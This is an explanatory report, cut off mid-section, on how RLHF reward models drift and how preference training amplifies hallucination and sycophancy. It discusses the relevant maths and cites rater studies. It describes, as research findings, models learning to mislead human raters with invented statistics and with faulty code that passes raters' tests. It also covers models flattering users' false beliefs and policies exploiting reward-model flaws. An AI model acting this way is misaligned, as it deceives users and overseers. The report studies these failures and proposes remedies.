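# Reward drift and reinforced hallucination in training from human feedback and its successor methods

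## How models are trained on preferences, and two ways the training goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

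RLHF can go wrong in two ways. As training proceeds, the predicted score can stop matching the judgement of the people whose preferences it is based on, which this report calls reward drift. Training can also reinforce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact, because people sometimes approve of confident falsehoods. Researchers have proposed several successors to RLHF, but they do not all fix the same problem.

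### The standard pipeline

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model adjusts its parameters to predict each next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but nothing in its training favours a helpful reply over a rambling one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), known as the InstructGPT paper, describes the later steps in the order that became standard.

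The next step is supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Writing good answers is slow and judging them is easier, so the contractors then ranked answers produced by the model. They ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

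*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example of preference data from a public dataset called PRISM. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct. Nothing in the procedure guaranteed that the rater would choose the correct answer, and a rater who did not know it might well have preferred the short, unhedged reply.

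OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The policy can be thought of as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reward model scores the answers, and no human looks at them during training. An algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then shifts the policy's probabilities in small steps towards the higher-scoring answers.

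Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, such as summaries, the share of answers containing made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. Human feedback can therefore reduce hallucination as well as increase it, depending on what the raters can see and what they reward.

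### From comparisons to a score

A comparison says which of two answers won, and a reward model needs a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A reward gap of 0 between two answers means that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the approach up to modern neural networks, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means finding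 the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that every rater's choices reflect a single hidden quality, with some noise. The noise is considerable, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

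### The objective and its ideal solution

Simply maximising the score would be reckless, because the reward model is only an estimate. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training (normally the supervised fine-tuned one). The quantity to maximise is

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

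The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model for a little extra reward.

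This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a method of their own:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$ by $e$ to the power of reward over $\beta$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it sums over every possible answer. PPO only approximates the solution, but the formula shows the distribution that training moves toward.

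Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the second scores one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the second answer grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises from 10% to 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and its probability passes 99.9%. A one-point gap means that only 73% of raters would choose the second answer, so the policy can end up giving an answer almost every time even though 27% of raters would choose the other one.

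The same exponential also magnifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, at $\beta = 0.1$ that answer gets 22,000 times the weight it should have relative to other answers. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, but language models give nearly every answer a little probability.

### Reward drift and rater error

Rafailov and colleagues explain the KL penalty partly as a way to keep the policy's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. That range is limited because the reward model learned from comparisons of particular answers, most of which, in InstructGPT's case, came from the supervised models that preceded reinforcement learning. Reward drift is the growing gap between the learned reward and raters' judgement as the policy changes and gives different answers. The term can mislead because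 the reward model may be frozen while the policy moves towards answers whose scores nobody has checked.

Christiano and colleagues saw this in 2017 with no language involved. Their method normally gathers comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them only at the start, the reward predictor captured just part of the true goal, and agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In the video game Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which produced endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. (The comparisons in that test came from a program that knew the true score, so human mistakes played no role.)

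*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the case in which no setting of the reward model's parameters fits human preferences everywhere. The reward model that best fits the answers in the original comparisons then differs from the one that best fits the policy's later answers, so training may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons of that original kind. Past some point, the learned reward can keep rising while quality by an independent standard falls, a stage called overoptimisation. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

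"Unavoidable" is probably too strong if it means that every run must show it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward from an AI judge that was calibrated once on answers by four other models and then frozen. While a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained against it, the gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat over 25,600 answers per run, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy. This shows that a frozen reward can keep tracking accuracy for a while as the policy changes, but the test used only one small policy and questions with an answer key, so it is little guide to open-ended chat.

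Reward drift also differs from a change in people's preferences, which would make the reward wrong even if the policy had not changed. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a reward that is out of date because preferences shifted over time from one that the policy exploits, and adds that the KL penalty fixes neither.

Training can still go wrong even if the reward model perfectly predicts every rater's choice on every answer the policy will ever give, because raters can prefer an answer that is false or worse. A perfectly accurate reward model copies this rater error. If 70% of raters prefer a fabricated reference to an honest "I could not find one", the Bradley–Terry formula gives the fabrication a reward about 0.85 points higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy then multiplies the fabrication's odds against the honest answer by nearly 5,000.

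Training methods commonly allow for human mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater picks at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Random errors mostly cancel out with enough data, but a shared preference for confident prose does not, and more data only makes the model learn it more precisely. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out such errors, because two people can agree on the same wrong answer. The instructions given to raters also matter. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

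Reward drift and rater error are separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. In reward drift, the reward model mispredicts which answers raters would prefer. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers corrects this, but the reward model still learns the raters' mistakes. In rater error, the raters misjudge what is true. Raters with time, expertise and a search engine would make fewer mistakes, but a reward model trained on even good judgements can still fail on answers unlike any the raters compared.

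### Why a pretrained model fabricates before any feedback

Models already produce hallucinations before they are trained on feedback. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn.

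DeepSeek-V3 had also been through later training, so the example shows that the habit survived it. The main result on the habit's origin is a theorem in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. Under the theorem, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

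Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how much the data is missing. If we remove one example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is exactly the share of examples whose fact appears only once. That share therefore estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the training never covered. This is an old statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate.

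A model has no information about a fact that its training data doesn't cover. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) treats the correct birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, because training cannot depend on an answer that never appeared. Any date the model names then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model could say "I don't know", but pretraining rewards matching the statistics of the text, and text that discusses birthdays usually states them. A model that matches those statistics names dates about as often as the text does, even when it can only guess.

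With the smaller terms written out, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the once-seen share, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. With a billion examples, the terms in $E$ and $N$ each subtract about half a percentage point. With a million, the term in $N$ alone subtracts about 12 points, so the "at least 20%" figure applies only to very large datasets. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier form of the bound and also constructed a calibrated algorithm that hallucinates at close to this rate, so a much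 higher floor is impossible in general.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors. Real data do, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher rates as a result.
- The facts are arbitrary, so no pattern links one person's birthday to another's. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast the publication date of a novel, which a model must have seen, with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which follows from a rule.
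- Training examples look like the questions that users later ask, and each fact has only one wording. Both are simplifications.
- The model is well calibrated, so that $\delta$ is small. Pretraining tends to produce this, because a badly calibrated model could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

Experiments broadly support this account. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and varied how many facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also grew. They then fine-tuned a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training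 made the model overconfident about those examples, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

A model can escape that result through worse calibration, but only in limited ways. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove in the 2023 framework that a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Their setting assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. In this setting, a model can avoid fabrication only by repeating what it has seen or declining to answer.

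A finished assistant need not hallucinate at the same rate, because the floor applies to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which no longer hallucinates should be poorly calibrated in their sense. Later training can move probability from invented dates to abstention, where the model answers that it does not know. According to the 2025 version, RLHF and some of its successors reduce certain hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The floor does determine where this training starts, with a reference model that puts probability on thousands of plausible inventions and some on "I don't know". The reward then determines which of these answers the exponential makes more likely.

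### The successor methods

Repeated retraining collects new comparisons on the current policy's answers and refits the reward model to them, which targets drift but does not correct rater error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the closed-form solution above so that the policy learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, but the comparisons still come from the same fallible raters. AI judges are language models that compare or score answers in place of people. They make new judgements cheap to collect, but replace the raters' errors with their own. Verifiable rewards come from checking an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Where such a check exists, it removes opinion from the score, but a score that counts only correct answers also rewards lucky guesses. Rewards for abstention give partial credit for "I don't know". If abstaining earns 0.75 of a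 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

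## Collecting preferences: how fabricated answers win and how training multiplies them

When raters cannot tell which of two answers is true, they judge mostly by how well and how confidently each is written. Training can turn a small preference for confident falsehoods among raters into a large one in the model.

### What a rater can check in three minutes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers 60 pence to check a pair of answers for errors. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, and so spent under three minutes on each pair. In that time the worker had to read a prompt and two answers, look for seven kinds of error, and follow the instructions to check any facts on Wikipedia or Google.

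The answers were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by five language models. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. The three researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
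| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every flag was right, the workers caught only about a fifth of the errors in normal answers and about one in eleven in assertive ones. They judged the assertive answers the most accurate of the three styles, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers were not neutral judges, since they knew what they were looking for, and each of their percentages is based on only about 60 answers. But neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of 22 points.

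Carelessness doesn't explain the gap either. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, and workers scored these lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time. Anyone who reads the prompt will notice an answer to the wrong question, but recognizing a wrong date requires knowing or looking up the right one.

In the same companion experiment, a separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, and a factual error lowered it much less. A rater may well treat an honest "I don't know" as a refusal and so mark it down more than a fabricated answer, which loses few points, or none if the rater misses the error. Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores (the correlation was 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues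 note that raters may find good answers more assertive.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call a model's habit of giving such answers sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from those labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

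Sharma and colleagues then ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions, in which a user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowd workers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The test is therefore a better guide to how well a strongly optimised model could mislead raters than to how often ordinary answers mislead them.

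The wording of the honest answer also matters a lot. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues didn't test abstentions, but a curt "I don't know" probably scores about as badly as a bare correction.

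Newer evidence suggests that raters' taste for agreement is weaker and patchier than this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it, and applied this to three preference datasets:

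| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment gathered judgements from annotators in five countries to study differing values. Much of the agreement with users was deserved. In hh-rlhf, for example, the more agreeable answer led by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim. The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral claims. The more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points on these claims in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in hh-rlhf, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

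Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. That seems right, but even a weak preference may be harmful. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and training can turn a preference of that size into a large change in behaviour.

People who use a model for their own purposes also seem to like agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. Approval clicks from live users therefore probably carry the same bias.

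### Raters do worse after the model has been trained

These studies had people judge a fixed set of answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines how RLHF's changes to the model affect people's judgement.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need over ten minutes to read the whole passage. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer, on questions that the model got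 wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF raised people's approval rate across all answers by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of answers that were correct barely changed, and most of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

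The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. This evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training, but people found it more convincing afterward. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the rater commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." After RLHF, the programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and began to pass all of the three to five tests a rater typically wrote, whereas its earlier faulty programs usually failed the first one. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) but still misjudged them more often.

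New human raters approved more of the policy's answers, so the reward model had passed on the raters' own weaknesses. Reward drift alone would not produce this pattern, because new raters would have rejected answers that only the reward model overrated.

The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward did not come from human comparisons. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their raters relied on a few simple tests, so they built a reward that did the same. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

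### How a small preference becomes a common behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training makes a behaviour more common. In an invented example, the reference model responds to a prompt by fabricating an answer 30% of the time and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Raters who see one response of each kind choose the fabrication 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fabrication's reward is therefore higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. The reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, so there is no reward drift.

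The ideal solution from the previous section multiplies the odds of fabrication by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This table shows how often the policy then fabricates, for several different groups of raters:

| Raters who choose the fabrication | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
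| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 0.7% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, training makes fabrication nearly universal if raters prefer it 60–40, and nearly eliminates it if they prefer abstention 60–40. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues' result covers any behaviour and any mix of answers. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

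$$\text{change in frequency of the behaviour} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance measures whether answers that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$, across the answers that the reference model gives. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those same answers. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.)

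To prove this, let $w = e^{r/\beta}$. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $w/Z$, so the behaviour's new frequency is the reference model's average of $g \times w$, divided by $Z$. Its old frequency was the average of $g$. Since $Z$ is the average of $w$, the new frequency minus the old one is the average of $g \times w$ minus the product of the averages of $g$ and $w$, all divided by $Z$. The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of $g$ and $w$.

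In the example at $\beta = 1$, setting the abstention's reward to 0 gives weights of 1 for abstaining and 1.5 for fabricating. Then $Z = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.15$, and the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.105$. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives about 0.09, so fabrication rises from 30% to 39%.

When optimisation is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and the result becomes simpler:

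$$\text{change} \;\approx\; \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \times \left(\text{mean reward with the behaviour} - \text{mean reward without it}\right)$$

Here $p$ is how often the reference model shows the behaviour. Under weak optimisation, a behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives a rise of 8.5 percentage points, close to the true 9.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 85 points, which would take fabrication from 30% to 115%, so the approximation no longer applies.

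Under strong optimisation, comparing average scores can even wrongly predict whether fabrications will become more or less common, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that every honest answer scores 1, while 95% of fabrications score 0 and the most convincing 5% score 3. Fabrications average only 0.15, and at $\beta = 1$ training reduces them from 30% of answers to 24%. But at $\beta = 0.5$ it increases them to 55%, nearly all of them convincing ones. Wen and colleagues' results make this possibility worrying. Even if raters catch most fabrications, training may make the ones they miss much more common.

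The factor $p(1-p)$ implies a way to avoid this amplification, which Shapira and colleagues mention. If the reference model is confident of the right answer and almost never shows the behaviour, training has almost nothing to amplify. But the initial rate has to be very low. With a 60–40 preference and $\beta = 0.1$, a reference model that fabricates 1% of the time becomes a policy that fabricates 37% of the time.

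### Does this happen with real reward models?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

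They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. A larger N made the model agree with users' mistakes more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of Meta's Llama 3 model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before it.

These reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, so optimising against them should help. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that stronger optimisation against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

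The 30–40% figure is also less certain than the theorem. One set of answers came from a model told to support the user and the other from a model told to be accurate, so the answers may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for this. The reward models were small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, while companies often use much larger ones.

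The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither, and reward drift can add to the effect or counteract it. As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level while changing the policy as little as possible. In the fabrication example, the corresponding penalty equals the reward gap, 0.405, for any value of $\beta$.

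They did not train a model with this penalty. It requires a detector that spots the bad answers, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to evade it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Even a perfect version of the penalty would only stop fabrication from rising above 30%. Reducing it below that level takes a larger penalty or better judgements from raters.

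### Choices that make raters harder to fool

The fabrication table gives data collection a fairly clear target, which is for most raters to choose an honest answer over a fabricated one. Several design choices could help, but the evidence for them is uneven.

#### Fact-checking tools

The argument for giving raters search engines and other tools is that raters can't reward accuracy they can't check, but access alone doesn't seem to be enough. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to use Wikipedia or Google, and the workers still missed most of the errors. Wen and colleagues let programmers run whatever tests they liked, and the trained model's programs passed them.

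Giving raters the evidence itself looks more promising. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 models for hallucinations, using verified correct answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both could still make the same mistake, but that is less likely when they compare answers with verified facts.

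The drawback is that someone has to find the correct answers first. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sensible way to limit this work. Annotators compared each answer with a set of reference answers and consulted outside sources only for claims the references didn't settle. Open-ended requests may have no reference answer, in which case the rater has to do the research.

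#### Experts and more time

Experts should recognise errors that others would have to look up. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained and well-motivated raters. When they checked answers themselves, they found several times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. But they also took more care over each answer, so the difference could come from expertise, effort or both.

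Wen and colleagues' results suggest that how long raters have to judge an answer matters a lot. Their freelancers were experienced readers with a bonus for being right, yet they approved about two-thirds of the RLHF-trained model's wrong answers. The answer key for the same questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise warns that raters under time pressure may fall back on superficial features. Slower judgements cost more, so it probably makes sense to save them for answers with checkable claims.

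#### More raters for each comparison

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people. This helps if most raters are right and the mistakes are scattered, but a majority vote makes things worse if most raters are wrong. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the fabrication, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. A reward model trained on those majority votes gives the fabrication a larger advantage, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy fabricates 99.9% of the time instead of 96%.

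Working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that people who work under prolonged stress may start to reward different things, perhaps including emotional validation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who wrote the paper, have no data on this yet, but if many raters did shift this way, averaging their ratings would not remove the error.

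#### Separate labels for truth and style

A single preference combines a rater's view of an answer's accuracy with their reaction to its tone, length and everything else they noticed. If raters label factual errors separately, developers can decide how much to deduct for an error instead of leaving that to each rater's taste. In the fabrication example, any deduction larger than 0.405 would make fabrication less common than it was before training.

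This works only if raters find the errors. If they flag about one fabrication in eleven, as the crowd workers did with assertive answers, the average deduction shrinks to about an eleventh of its intended size. Separate labels also aren't fully independent. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer paired with the wrong prompt, the workers marked it down for factual errors too, although its facts were no worse. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the other labels, and a good one could presumably hide errors in the same way.

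Asking raters about errors seems to make them pay more attention to errors. The overall scores of workers who first went through the list of errors tracked those errors more closely than the scores of workers who never saw the list. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also recommends telling raters to "prioritize accuracy over fluency" when they must give a single verdict, and letting them answer "unsure". Allowing "unsure" seems especially useful for claims that a rater cannot check, because a forced choice would mostly record which answer sounded better.

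Labelling confident falsehoods separately from hesitant mistakes also helps, because developers can then penalise the falsehoods more heavily. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026*, for example, count a made-up claim as a hallucination only if the answer presents it as fact, and treat a wrong answer that admits uncertainty as an ordinary error.

#### Who labels, and what they compare

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the person who wrote a prompt should not judge the answers to it, because someone who holds a misconception will favour the answer that shares it. In Chatbot Arena, people judge answers to their own prompts and strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, which fits this idea. But the three datasets also differ in users, topics and instructions, so this is weak support.

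Sharma and colleagues' results for bare and explained corrections suggest also changing the comparisons, so that raters see honest answers that are as well written as the fabricated ones. An abstention that says what is known, what isn't and where to look has a better chance than a bare "I don't know". If the data contains only curt abstentions, the reward model may learn to penalize abstaining when raters objected only to the curtness.

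#### Auditing the raters

Ordinary quality checks can miss the errors that matter most here. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study passed the attention check and agreed fairly well about factual errors, but missed most of them. It would be more useful to mix answers containing known fabrications with the real ones and count how often raters choose the fabricated answers. This directly estimates the percentage in the left-hand column of the fabrication table.

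Developers can also audit their existing data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, then reweighting the data so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. In Chatbot Arena, an overall average would have hidden the 23-point lead for agreement with invalid moral claims.

Auditing the reward model shows which of the raters' habits it has picked up. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts in hh-rlhf for 19 features and measured how much each feature raised the score an open reward model gave. With the other features held constant, eloquence added 1.40 points before the model was trained on hh-rlhf and 0.81 points afterwards, so training on this dataset reduced the reward for eloquence.

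The same audit found that the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. Some of those human labels were probably mistaken or arbitrary, so the disagreements shouldn't all be counted as failures of the reward model. In the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training on hh-rlhf, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% in the pairs where the reward model agreed both times. Two models can share a bias, so GPT-4 Turbo's labels can't settle which human labels were wrong, and replacing human raters with AI judges would raise the same problem. GPT-4 Turbo's labels can still help identify comparisons that a person with access to the facts should recheck more slowly.

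## Optimising the learned reward: why its scores stop tracking human judgement

Reward drift can occur even when raters compare answers carefully and accurately. Their judgements make the reward model reliable on the kinds of answers they compared, but training then moves the policy towards other kinds, especially answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### How training finds overrated answers

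As the policy changes, it starts to give answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons. The reward model scores these by extending patterns from the old answers, and some scores are too high and others too low. Training makes the overrated answers more common and the underrated ones less common, so the average score rises faster than the quality of the answers.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, its reward became inflated, and the training run collapsed. The paper gives no figures for this case and doesn't explain why apologies scored well. Perhaps apologies in the original comparisons often came with something raters liked, such as a polite correction. Length, heavy formatting and emojis can also raise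 the score without improving the answer.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's answers is a needless apology, and the reward model scores it one point above every other answer, though raters would not prefer it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the apology grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the ideal policy gives it 69% of the time.

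An ordinary accuracy test on 10,000 new comparisons of the reference model's answers would include about two of the apologies, so this error could change the measured accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise.

### Three causes of overrating

#### Too little data

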